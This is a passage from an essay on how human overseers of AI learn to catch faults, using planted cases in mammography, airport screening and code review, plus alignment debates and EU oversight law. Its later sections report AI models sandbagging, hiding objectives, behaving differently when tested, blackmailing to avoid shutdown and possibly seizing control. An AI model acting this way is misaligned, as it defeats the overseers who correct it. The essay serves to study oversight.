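Mammogram readers can practise on test sets, collections of old images from women whose later health is known. Geller, Bogart and colleagues (2014), in *Educational interventions to improve screening mammography interpretation*, ran a randomised trial of two courses built on such images. They first tested 119 radiologists on 109 mammograms and noted which kinds of finding the radiologists missed or misread. They then chose 40 teaching cases with those kinds of finding, 18 of them cancers.

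One group worked through the cases alone on a DVD. For each case, they decided whether to recall the woman for more tests and marked the most important finding. The program immediately showed whether they were right, then displayed the image again with the finding marked and explained. A second group worked through the same cases in a one-day seminar led by two experts, and a control group got neither course until the trial was over. In all, 102 radiologists finished the trial. With one exception, those who took a course received a final test about three to nine months later.

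The DVD group's odds of finding a lesion that experts would recall rose 1.34 times as much as the control group's, a result of borderline statistical significance. With that difference, a radiologist who would otherwise find 60% of such lesions would find about 67%. The DVD group was also more likely to be right when it recalled a woman, and it raised no more false alarms. The seminar group found no more lesions than the control group and raised more false alarms.

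No group clearly improved at finding cancers, as opposed to finding all the cases the experts would have recalled. The final test contained only 15 cancers, so it could easily have missed a small gain. The control group also improved when scored against the experts' decisions, perhaps because they too received reports on their test results. Still, this is one of the few trials that measured the gain from immediate answers months later, and some of that gain remained.

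Giving radiologists statistics about their real work seems to help less. *Impact of an Educational Intervention Designed to Reduce Unnecessary Recall* (Carney, Abraham and colleagues, 2012) tested a one-hour online programme that showed each radiologist how rare cancer was among their own patients, and how their recall rate, cancer detection rate and other results compared with those of their peers and national benchmarks. The researchers measured recalls in actual practice over two nine-month periods.

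Recalls did not fall. After adjustment for earlier rates, the 22 radiologists who completed the programme had 11% higher odds of recalling a woman in the first nine months than the 19 in the control group. The difference was no longer significant in the next nine months. Carney and colleagues interpret this as no effect and suspect that the hour-long programme was too short. Another possible reason is that radiologists learn from an audit that they recall too many women, but not which women they recalled unnecessarily. Kahneman's statistics from the officer school had the same weakness. But the two trials differed in length and in what they measured, so they don't prove that worked cases are better than audits.

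Better scores on test sets matter only if they carry over to patients, and the evidence that they do is encouraging but weak. Health Imaging's *Supplemental training packs potential to improve performance in reading screening mammograms* describes a review of studies on extra training in reading mammograms. Sensitivity improved in every study that measured it on a test set, and recall rates improved in 83% of the studies that measured them in actual screening. The training varied so much that the reviewers could not say which kind works best.

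*Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* linked 41 readers' test scores to changes in how many cancers they found at work. Readers who caught more of the cancers in the test set tended to improve more at work (a correlation of 0.69). But so did readers who raised more false alarms on the test, so some may have found more cancers by recalling women more readily rather than by learning to see better. The study had no control group, and keener readers might have improved without any test sets.

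All breast screening readers in the United Kingdom must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that tests them on 60 cases twice a year as a permanent part of the job (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*). In October 2021, the scheme added an optional set that focused on features that look suspicious but need no recall. The 317 readers who took the regular sets before and after it had a significantly lower recall rate afterwards. The study only compared results before and after, so other changes in those months could also explain the drop. But the optional set targeted one specific error, and a scheme for AI overseers could do the same.

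### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports plant cases with known answers in screeners' real work. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately displays a message that the threat was fictional. It also records each screener's hit rate, the share of planted threats they find. Under European rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must complete extra training and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

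*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which threat detection improved at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that did not. Screeners also found the work more engaging. Detailed performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check how large the gain is or which features of the system produce it.

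Because the planted cases keep coming, they can be useful even if their effect doesn't last. Screeners seem to need continuing practice anyway. According to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, several studies found that they need recurrent computer-based training to keep their detection performance high.

Screeners typically find 80% to 90% of the planted threats. That probably overstates the share of real threats they would find, because some planted images look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 such images from a European airport where the average hit rate was 88%. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. Others were technically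 fine but showed a weapon where no terrorist would have hidden it, for example a gun lying on top of a small purse.

Most of the unrealistic images showed loose items in trays, where 65% looked unrealistic. Inside a bag, where other objects covered the threat, only 8% did. The researchers still think the hit rate is useful for comparing screeners, because those who find more planted threats also do better on a separate certification test. But a screener who catches 88% of planted threats can't assume they would catch 88% of real ones.

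### Bursts of frequent targets

Known cases can also counteract the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes how Wolfe and colleagues tested this in 2007 with a simulated baggage search. People judged 1,000 images without feedback, and 2% of those images contained a target. They also judged ten bursts of 40 images, scattered among the others, in which half the images had a target and people learned immediately whether they were right. With the bursts, people missed no larger a share of targets when 2% of images had one than when 50% did.

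However, they also raised more false alarms, so their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, stayed about the same. The bursts had made them more willing to report a target. Two later studies, one with people who screen for cervical cancer and one with newly trained baggage screeners, found that bursts increased sensitivity as well. The effect on sensitivity may depend on the kind of image.

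Chen and Howe tested a version for breast screening. In Australia, two radiologists read every mammogram. Chen and Howe had one person read each image, used the time saved to add images that always contained a target, and gave feedback on those. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44% without adding to anybody's workload. In two small experiments, students found more targets this way than under double reading, but they also seemed to raise more false alarms and did not clearly get better at telling images with a target from images without one. Chen and Howe could not recommend a clinical trial.

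Researchers disagree about how long the effect of a burst lasts. Chen and Howe cite evidence that it wears off within a few dozen images. But Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found no fading over hours or even days. He used data from 803 people who judged photographs of skin lesions in an app, in blocks of 80. After a block with feedback, people were more willing to call a lesion cancer in the next block if half of the lesions had been cancers, and less willing if only 20% had been. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next one, and no kind of block reliably made people better at telling cancers from harmless moles.

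The next block was only 80 images long, less than a day's work for a reviewer who judges 100 actions a day, so the result doesn't show that one training session would keep her alert for a month. It does show that honest feedback on ordinary work, where faults are rare, may make her less likely to flag a fault. A course in which half of the changes are faulty would probably make her send back more changes, including sound ones.

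Short bursts take people away from their real work, so Becker and colleagues tested scattering single planted targets through that work. Students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. In one part of the session, the researchers added 50 displays that each contained a T and showed its position afterwards. The students then found more of the real targets, with no rise in false alarms. Scattering the planted targets worked about as well as a single burst.

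In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they found more real Ts but no more real Os. A third experiment, which used eye tracking, may explain this. People looked earlier at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen more often among the planted targets. Similarly, if all the faults planted for a code reviewer were leaked passwords, she might get quicker at finding leaked passwords but no better at finding memory leaks.

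In a fourth experiment, planted targets helped students find the common letter even when they weren't told afterward where the targets had been, probably because the planting made that letter seem more frequent. With this feedback, students also got better at finding the letter that was planted less often. All these gains came within a single session while targets were still being planted, so the experiments don't show what happens when the planting stops.

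### Letting the automation fail in training

Overseers also need to learn that a system they rely on can be wrong. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), cited by Trattner, found that people checked an aid's advice more after experiencing its failures than after only hearing about them. A trainer could therefore have the aid give some wrong advice during the course.

People who check more don't necessarily catch more errors, because they can look at the right evidence and still misread it. The extra caution may also wear off. In the earlier example of Trattner's formula, a learner who had seen two errors in 20 cases put the assistant's reliability at 90%. If she then sees 300 correct answers in a row at work, which would take three days for a reviewer who judges 100 actions a day, her estimate rises to 99%. The formula hasn't been tested on people, but it suggests that overseers should keep seeing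 failures after the course ends.

### Flaws planted in AI models

AI researchers have begun to use planted flaws to test auditors, the people who examine a model for dangerous behaviour. In an auditing exercise, one team plants a flaw in a model, and other teams search for it without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues used a hidden objective as the flaw in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) concerns models that deliberately perform below their ability in a test, which is called sandbagging.

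Ordinary auditing gives very poor feedback on such flaws. If an auditor clears a model that secretly pursues a goal of its own, the goal may not become apparent for years, and if it never does, nobody learns that the audit failed. In an exercise, the team that planted the flaw can reveal it as soon as the search ends. The auditors then learn whether they found it, which methods pointed towards it and which suspicions were false. They can also re-examine the same model knowing the answer, as the radiologists in Geller's trial did with their mammograms.

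Auditors learn slowly from these exercises mainly because each one yields only one answer. An auditor who finds the flaw in five of ten exercises knows her success rate only to within about 31 percentage points either way. That is enough to make her doubt that she always succeeds, but not to show her how confident to be. She will also search harder when she knows there is a flaw to find. The exercises can measure how often auditors would report a flaw in a sound model only if some of the models are sound and the auditors know that some are.

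### Planted errors in the output of AI systems

Overseers who review many small outputs can check their judgment against far more known answers. *EduPanel* (2026) gives an example of a test with planted errors. EduPanel is an AI system that rates teaching videos. Its developers changed some of its ratings to be wrong by two, three or four points, then asked experts how far they agreed with the ratings.

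The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, so they could evidently tell right from wrong to some extent. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. About a quarter of the ratings used to compare their responses were wrong, a much larger share than a reviewer of a reliable agent would see. Given the prevalence effect, the catch rate might be even lower in everyday use.

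Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command in Claude Code was a similar test. Both studies measured how well people oversee AI now, but neither tested whether practice with planted errors makes them better. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same planted errors, with immediate answers for one group and no answers for the other, then testing both groups months later on errors that neither had seen.

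### Two seeded faults a day

An organisation could run such a scheme continuously. Suppose the engineer reviews 100 actions a day, of which 98 are real and two are seeded errors, known faults that somebody has placed among the real ones. If she approves a seeded action, the system blocks it and shows her what she missed. The organisation would first want to know her catch rate.

If her true catch rate is c and she has judged n seeded faults, the usual 95% margin of error is

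1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n)

Setting this equal to 0.10 and solving for n gives

n = 384 × c(1 − c)

The table shows how long it takes to estimate her catch rate to within 10 percentage points. The formula is only approximate when c is close to 0 or 1.

| True catch rate | Seeded faults needed | Working days at two a day |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 93 | 47 |
| 50% | 97 | 49 |
| 80% | 62 | 31 |
| 90% | 35 | 18 |

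Nobody knows her catch rate at the start, so the organisation should plan for the worst case, which is 49 working days, or about ten weeks. Estimating the rate to within 5 points would take four times as many seeded faults and 193 working days. Estimating it separately for each of four kinds of fault, to within 10 points each, would take about as long.

Pooling reviewers' results helps if a figure for the whole team is enough. Twenty reviewers who each see two different seeded faults a day produce a team average within three days, but that average could hide one reviewer who misses nearly every fault.

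The scheme takes up 2% of her time and gives her far more to learn from. Over a year of 250 working days, she judges 500 seeded faults. If she catches 40%, she learns of 300 misses, each on the day she made it and with the action still in front of her. In the earlier example, she learned of six misses a year, some months late. Improvement would also show much sooner. In 25 days, she would judge 50 seeded faults and catch about 20 at a 40% catch rate or about 40 at 80%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

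The organisation can also use her catch rate to estimate how many real faults she misses. If she stopped 40 real faults in a year and catches 40% of all real faults, there were about 100 and she missed about 60. If six of those caused visible problems, the surfacing rate is 10%, which the organisation could not work out from her ordinary record. The estimate is rough, because if her catch rate could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, she may have missed as few as 40 faults or as many as 93.

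An overseer could catch every seeded fault by rejecting everything, so her catch rate doesn't show how many sound actions she stops. To measure false alarms, someone has to check a sample of the real actions she rejects, or seed some actions that look suspicious but are known to be sound, as the PERFORMS scheme did with mammograms. She also has to record how sure she is of each decision before anyone can tell whether she is calibrated.

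Seeding also changes the job it measures. If 0.4% of the agent's real actions are faulty, two seeded faults a day raise the share of faulty actions in her queue to about 2.4%. Because faults are about six times as common, she may catch a larger share of them than she would without seeding. That helps while the seeding continues, but the organisation shouldn't assume that her catch rate will stay the same after it stops.

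### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

The estimate would be most seriously wrong if seeded faults were easier to spot than real ones. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of the seeded faults but only 40% of the real ones. If she stopped 40 real faults, she would conclude that there were 50 and that she missed 10, when there were actually 100 and she missed 60. The feedback she gets on seeded cases would be prompt, frequent and correct, but it would still make her badly overconfident about her work.

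Hogarth and colleagues describe this mismatch between the learning setting and the target setting. If the seeded faults are a fair sample of the real ones, she is in their Case B, where chance errors average out with experience. If they cover only some kinds of real fault, she is in Case C, where part of the relevant experience is missing. If they also have features that real faults lack, such as clumsy formatting where somebody edited the agent's work, she is in Case E. She may then learn to spot the editing, as some airport screeners recognise planted threats because they look artificial.

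Realistic faults seem hard to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI systems, not people, with 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The first set was so easy that current models solved it immediately. To make better ones, the researchers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes, so that a careful reviewer would have to notice something important was missing. Such omissions are probably common in agents' work too, for example when a change leaves out a permission check, and there is no edited line to reveal them.

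Planted faults don't have to be identical to the real ones to be useful practice. In the 2007 experiment on bursts, practice helped even though the guns and knives in the practice images were different from the ones people later had to find. In another experiment from that research, frequently showing one kind of tool helped people find a rarer tool. But showing a water bottle in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Practice seems to carry over between similar targets, though nobody can say in advance which software faults will seem similar to a reviewer.

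Past incidents can supply realistic faults, because AI agents actually made them. A company can take an action that caused trouble, recreate the circumstances in which a reviewer approved it, and show it to another reviewer. Geller and colleagues built their course similarly. All 18 cancers in it were real, and the original radiologists had missed three of them. The course could include those three because researchers had followed the women for a year and linked their mammograms to later diagnoses.

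Without that kind of follow-up, a library of incidents contains only the faults that surfaced, so a reviewer trained on it is still in Case C. If only 10% of missed faults surface, the library may consist mostly of faults that caused crashes or angered customers, with hardly any security holes. An audit of a random sample of approved actions would find some of the silent faults, and the company can use each one to train all its reviewers.

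Reviewers can't learn from past incidents what a new kind of failure looks like. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the faults that resemble those in the library and 20% of the rest. While all the agent's faults are familiar, her 80% catch rate on seeded faults matches her catch rate on real ones. If the supplier replaces the model and half of the new model's faults are unfamiliar, she catches only 50% of the real faults but still catches 80% of the seeded ones. Training the agent on reviewers' decisions could have the same effect if it removes the faults reviewers have learned to see and leaves the others.

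The company can shorten the gap by testing each new model before release and seeding the faults that testers find. It could also keep a few kinds of fault out of the reviewers' training and use them only to measure how well reviewers handle faults they haven't practised on. This would show whether their skill extends beyond the library, but only for faults that somebody has already thought of.

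## Whether oversight can do without trained instinct

Seeded faults can train an overseer only on failures that somebody has already thought of, and the scheme takes continual work to run. A company that would rather not depend on her instincts at all could score each of the agent's actions with a formula, pool reports with other companies, or have a second AI system do the reviewing. These methods all have advantages over a tired reviewer, but they mostly rely on records of how earlier cases turned out, so they also lack the outcomes she never hears about.

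### When formulas beat experts

Kahneman and Klein cite a 2000 review by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgments with formulas, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, while 65 showed no difference. Some of the formulas' largest advantages were in predicting college grades, throat infections, job turnover and suicide attempts.

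Kahneman and Klein don't take this as proof that the clinicians reasoned badly. The studies had not found clear cases in which clinicians missed a highly valid cue that the formula used. Most of the tasks were noisy or complex, and the formulas were often wrong too. The formulas still did better because statistical analysis is good at finding weak cues, and because a formula uses a cue the same way every time, while people who see the same case twice often judge it differently.

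A formula that imitates a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person because it is more consistent. In a 1970 study, Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments, without using the correct diagnoses, and tested the formulas on new cases. They were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied.

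This is attractive for oversight because a company could build such a formula without knowing any outcomes. Suppose a formula fitted to the engineer's decisions has a correlation of 0.5 with whether a change is faulty. Her decisions have a correlation of only 0.8 with the formula, because she is sometimes hurried or tired. If that variation is pure noise, her decisions have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, with the faults. The formula removes the noise but keeps her blind spots. If she never looks at permission checks, the formula will leave them out too. The company would also still need outcomes to find out how well the formula predicts faults.

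Kahneman and Klein conclude that algorithms clearly outperform people in two situations. In the first, validity is so low that people can't find the weak patterns or apply them consistently. In the second, validity is very high and people fail only through lapses of attention, as the driver of an airport shuttle train might. Code review includes tasks of both kinds. A formula might do better than a reviewer at predicting which large redesigns will cause trouble, and a scanner should look for leaked passwords because a reviewer's attention can lapse. A reviewer's instincts are most useful between these extremes, for faults with fairly reliable signs that nobody has managed to write down.

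### What a formula needs

Building a formula also has strict requirements. Kahneman and Klein list five: confidence that it includes the right variables, a reliable and measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, a benefit that justifies the cost, and conditions that are unlikely to change so much that the formula becomes obsolete.

They consider deciding on personal loans a good use for algorithms. Few borrowers default, which makes defaults hard to predict. Lenders that replaced loan officers with formulas got faster, cheaper and fairer decisions. Serious faults in code are also rare, but a lender eventually learns whether each borrower repaid, while the engineer's company never learns whether most of the changes she approved were sound.

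Two groups of 1,000 actions from her year's work can illustrate how this affects a formula. Actions in the first group rewrite a test, and actions in the second change who has permission to use a function. The groups are equally risky, but she is good at spotting faults in the first and poor at spotting faults in the second, where they also rarely cause visible trouble.

| | Rewrites a test | Changes permissions |
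|---|---|---|
| Faulty actions | 20 | 20 |
| Faults she stopped | 15 | 2 |
| Missed faults that surfaced | 3 | 0 |
| Fault rate on record | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| True fault rate | 2% | 2% |

A formula fitted to this record would wrongly rate permission changes as nine times safer than rewritten tests, and it would make the same mistake every time. Ten more years of the same kind of records would only make the rating look better supported.

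Delay is much less of a problem for a formula than for a person. A computer can store every detail of a change in January, match it to a crash in June, and learn as much as if the crash had come the next day. It can also combine the records of hundreds of reviewers, which helps with rare faults. The fifth requirement is harder to meet, because the supplier may replace the model behind the agent before the company has collected enough cases. Missing outcomes and changing systems harm formulas as much as they harm human reviewers. The company could audit a random sample of approved actions to supply the missing outcomes, which would also help human reviewers.

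Somebody also has to notice when a formula stops working. Kahneman and Klein agree that people must keep supervising algorithms that replace human judgment, but they point out that this is difficult because people become more passive when an algorithm is in charge. The company then needs people to judge the formula's scores instead of the agent's actions, and failures may be even harder to see in the scores.

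One procedure they recommend needs no past outcomes. In a premortem, which Klein devised, a team describes its plan and then imagines that the plan has ended in disaster. Each member takes two minutes to write down why, and a facilitator collects the reasons one person at a time, starting with the leader. People come up with more criticisms when they are told that failure is certain, and the exercise makes it easier to voice doubts about a plan the organisation has already committed to. A team about to let an agent change its payment system might think of missing permission checks this way, before they have caused any trouble. But a premortem can't show how likely each disaster is, and the team can list only what its members can imagine.

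### Learning from a handful of events

An organisation can also learn things that none of its overseers knows. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist might correct an AI-generated report about one patient. In the systemic layer, developers review results over days or weeks and may retrain the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce legal and contractual duties. A reviewer with poor instincts does less harm if the developers notice a pattern in the errors she lets through. But the developers also have few serious failures to learn from.

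*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) discusses two strategies organisations use to learn when they have little history to draw on. The first is to experience each event more richly. If an agent deletes a customer database, for example, the company can do more than record one failure. It can ask what the reviewer saw, what the agent had been doing in the previous hour, and who else could have stopped it. The second strategy is to simulate experience, for instance by working out what would have happened if the backup had failed as well.

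Neither strategy guarantees that the lessons will be correct. An investigator who studies one deletion in detail will find dozens of unusual circumstances, most of them unrelated to the deletion. To tell causes from coincidences, the company needs to compare similar events, and it can find many more of them by including near misses.

### Near misses in aviation

TWA Flight 514 crashed on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport after the pilot misunderstood an ambiguous message from air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. AOPA, an American pilots' association, says that another airline had warned its own pilots about a similar near miss but had not told other airlines. After the crash, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect near misses from the whole industry.

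The aviation reporting system gets people to report their own mistakes by making it safe to do so (Tamuz, 2004, in *Understanding Accident Precursors*). NASA runs it, so pilots don't report to the regulator that could punish them. Reporting is voluntary, and the staff remove the names of people and airlines. A pilot who reports a possible violation can still face sanctions but won't lose the right to fly. Retired pilots and air traffic controllers read the reports, decide which ones matter for safety, and search the database for similar cases. Because they see reports from across the country, they can spot a pattern in events that would look isolated to any one airline.

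Pooling reports could help AI overseers spot rare faults. If an agent makes a particular kind of fault once in a million actions, a reviewer who judges 25,000 actions a year will encounter it about once in 40 years, but 2,000 such reviewers will together encounter it about 50 times a year. Even if they notice only one in ten, a shared system would get about five reports a year, which may be enough to show what the faults have in common.

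Reporting near misses also exposes more faults, because nobody has to be harmed first. If an agent tries to delete a live database and a permission setting stops it, the attempt leaves a record. But pooling reports of accidents and near misses doesn't solve the problem of silent faults, such as a security hole that nobody has noticed.

The reports can't show how common a fault is, either. Tamuz warns that a rise or fall in voluntary reports doesn't reliably reflect a change in safety, since people may have become more or less willing to report. An overseer could learn from such reports what a dangerous action looks like, and so get better at detecting faults. But she wouldn't learn from them how often the agent makes such faults, so the reports would do little to improve her calibration.

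Even a clear warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Aviation safety analysts noticed that skilled pilots were nearly losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed following distance. The reports didn't reach the right people at the regulator, which took no corrective action until after several accidents. In a hospital example from Tamuz that is even closer to AI oversight, pharmacists carefully recorded the prescribing errors they had caught by phoning the doctors, but the pharmacy didn't report these errors back to the doctors as a group or to the people who trained them. Similarly, a reviewer's rejections are useful only if someone studies them.

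People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016) reports that a study led by Peter Madsen found that American airlines learned well from accidents but ignored too many near misses. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015), the likely reason is that an averted collision can look like proof that the safety system works, which it sometimes is. If a permission setting blocks a dangerous command, one engineer may conclude that the settings are good and another that the agent is dangerous, and both may be right.

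The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) argues that organisations can learn without unwanted events, because ordinary work contains early signs of gradual change. A software company could watch for an agent making longer code changes or asking for more permissions than it used to. The company would quickly learn that the agent's behaviour had changed, but it would still need to see outcomes to tell whether the change was dangerous.

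### AI judges and who checks them

The company could also pay for much more checking if AI did it. An AI judge, a model that reads and rates another system's output, can read every action for a fraction of what a human reviewer costs. Developers already rely on such judges. Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), describes Anthropic's method in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). One AI system tries to get the model under test to misbehave by putting it in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people. A second AI system then judges what the model did. Leike calls this method very imperfect but the best measure of alignment available.

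A company can learn an AI judge's catch rate far faster than a person's. If the judge catches 80% of seeded faults, a test with 1,000 of them measures that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. The judge might finish the test in an afternoon, while a reviewer who got two seeded faults a day would need two years. The judge also doesn't remember long stretches without faults, so they can't make it complacent. For both the judge and the reviewer, the result applies to real faults only if the seeded ones resemble them.

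A second judge may add much less than it seems to. Suppose two judges each miss 20 of 100 faults. About 4 faults will get past both if their errors are unrelated, but all 20 could if the judges are built on similar models and share blind spots. Someone who saw only the verdicts might take the judges' agreement as strong evidence in either case. A reader's comment on Leike's post raises this worry about AI systems that do alignment research. Human scientists catch one another's errors partly because they make different ones, while closely related models may make the same ones.

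People therefore still have to check the judge by auditing some of the actions it passed as well as those it flagged. If they audit only the flagged actions, they will see its false alarms but none of its misses. That puts them in the engineer's original position, though the judge's misses may be rarer and subtler than the agent's mistakes. AI judges make it practical to examine every action, but the company still needs some trustworthy answers that don't come from the judges.

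### Failures that give no warning

All of these methods assume that a dangerous kind of failure will appear in some form while people can still correct it. Some alignment researchers think the worst failures won't. John Wentworth makes this case in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argues that if this process can make AI safe, humanity will probably survive, so researchers should prepare mainly for the ways it could fail.

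Oversight without trained instinct fails if people train a system to hide its problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers fix some faults but stop the software from reporting the others. Wentworth believes that training AI on human approval also teaches it to hide problems, and experiments by Wen and colleagues later gave his view some support.

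It also breaks down if nobody knows what to look for. Suppose an AI system designs a cheap fusion generator that works exactly as promised. The generator can also easily be turned into a bomb, but the user shares the plans online without asking about this. Testing it as a generator, however thoroughly, would not have prompted the question. Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. The harm to people appeared only after decades of large-scale use, and no laboratory test could have shown it.

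Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, adds that a system might behave differently because people are testing it. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), he compares AI with cars. A test crash gives a good idea of what will happen in a real crash, and a car doesn't know it is being tested, but an advanced AI system might. If testers see less deception after training, the system may have become more honest, or it may only have become better at avoiding detection, like the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed clean for years because he hid his drug use so well.

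Even a system that is truly well behaved while people control it might act differently once it could take control from them. Karnofsky compares this to King Lear, who judged his daughters by how they treated him while he still had a kingdom to give away. Nobody can safely test how an AI system would act in that position, because the test would require giving it a real chance to take over. He also doubts that studying today's weaker systems will tell researchers enough about much more capable ones, just as experiments on mice can't settle every question about human medicine.

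Together these essays suggest that overseers may get no feedback on the worst failures until it is too late to use it, which is a stronger claim than that feedback will be slow. If almost no failures surface, even a very long clean record sets no useful limit on the failure rate under the rule of three described earlier. Overseers could not develop an instinct for such failures or fit a statistical formula to them.

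### Why AI may be easier to study

On the other hand, AI developers can record every step an agent takes, return it to an earlier point and run it again as often as they like. In these ways AI systems are easier to study than patients or wars, since a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point and nobody can refight a war with one decision changed.

Suppose developers run an agent 1,000 times on a task with obvious monitoring and 1,000 times with the monitoring apparently switched off. If it breaks a rule in 2 of the first 1,000 runs and 30 of the second, the difference is far too large to be chance, and within a day they have learned that the agent behaves worse when it seems to be unwatched. But if the agent recognises both situations as tests, it may behave perfectly in all 2,000 runs, and the developers will learn very little.

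Max Harms, a novelist and alignment researcher, weighs these possibilities in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (October 2025), a reply to Wentworth. He agrees that pursuing a safe superintelligence by trial and error would be reckless and would probably fail, but he doesn't think anyone can be sure it would fail. Researchers could isolate single copies of a system, slow them down and try to make them believe nobody was watching. Thinking aloud, he puts the chance of disaster at 25% from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what people really want. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%.

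A critic who replied to Harms objects that when people can't measure something directly and use a proxy, they are usually wrong about how the two are related, so what they observe may push their beliefs in the wrong direction as easily as the right one. The critic thinks some fields make progress anyway because enough of their customers can recognise a bad product. Customers can recognise code that crashes, but not code with a hidden security hole.

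Leike bases his optimism on measurements. Between May and November 2025, Anthropic's models scored steadily better in its automated audits. In earlier tests, most models trained heavily by trial and error were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added training aimed at this kind of behaviour, and the measured rate has been essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike also considered whether the models had only learned to recognise the tests. When Anthropic removed training data that had made one model more likely to recognise tests, the finished model was less aware of being tested and better behaved. He concludes that awareness of tests played a fairly small part in the improvement.

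This is a good example of people finding a failure, changing the training and seeing a result within months. But Anthropic was grading its own models with AI judges. Leike also wrote before the incidents of summer 2026, when models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' systems during tests, so good audit scores had not ruled out serious failures. The incidents left records for investigators to study, as people who share Leike's view would expect.

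Leike himself says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models produce. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, makes the same point in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). As long as a person can read a record of what a model did and tell whether it was acceptable, developers can find problems and fix them. They would lose this source of correct answers if a system were much more capable than its overseers. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak says that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes.

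Hubinger proposes ways to create feedback where it would otherwise be missing. Researchers can build known flaws into models, as in the auditing exercises, and test which methods reveal or remove them. They can also study a model's internal workings. A more capable model may be better at acting well in a test, but it is not clear that it would be any better at hiding its reasons from someone who can inspect its computations.

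The two sides disagree mainly about whether lessons from tests and weaker systems will carry over to the situations that matter most. Hogarth and colleagues ask the same question about human experience. Wentworth's argument is weakest for the engineer's everyday work, because her company could find most of her memory leaks and security holes if it paid for enough audits. The argument is strongest for a system that conceals its failures until nobody can correct it, and neither better feedback on ordinary cases nor a sharper instinct would give much protection against such a system.

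### What European law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

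Neither article requires anyone to tell overseers how their decisions turned out, to include cases with known answers in their training, or to measure how many faults they catch. A company could give its overseers a course on the system's limits and a warning about over-reliance, then leave them to approve outputs for years without ever learning that they had missed a fault. If Trattner's model is right, the warning will soon lose its effect.

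The Act requires organisations to report serious incidents to the supplier and the authorities, and suppliers to monitor how their systems perform in use. No rule requires anyone to pass this information back to the person who approved the output, much as the pharmacists' records never reached the doctors. Article 26 also requires organisations to keep the system's logs for at least six months where they control them. If a fault took 120 working days to surface, logs kept for the minimum period would still be available, though only just. If it took a year, they would already be gone.

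Most of this would not apply to the engineer, because an ordinary coding agent is not a high-risk system under the Act. It would apply to people who oversee AI in hiring or credit scoring, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for such uses to December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, it postponed them to August 2028. A regulator could argue that a person who never hears about her mistakes lacks the "necessary competence", but the Act sets no test of competence, and nobody will know how strictly regulators read the phrase until the duties apply.
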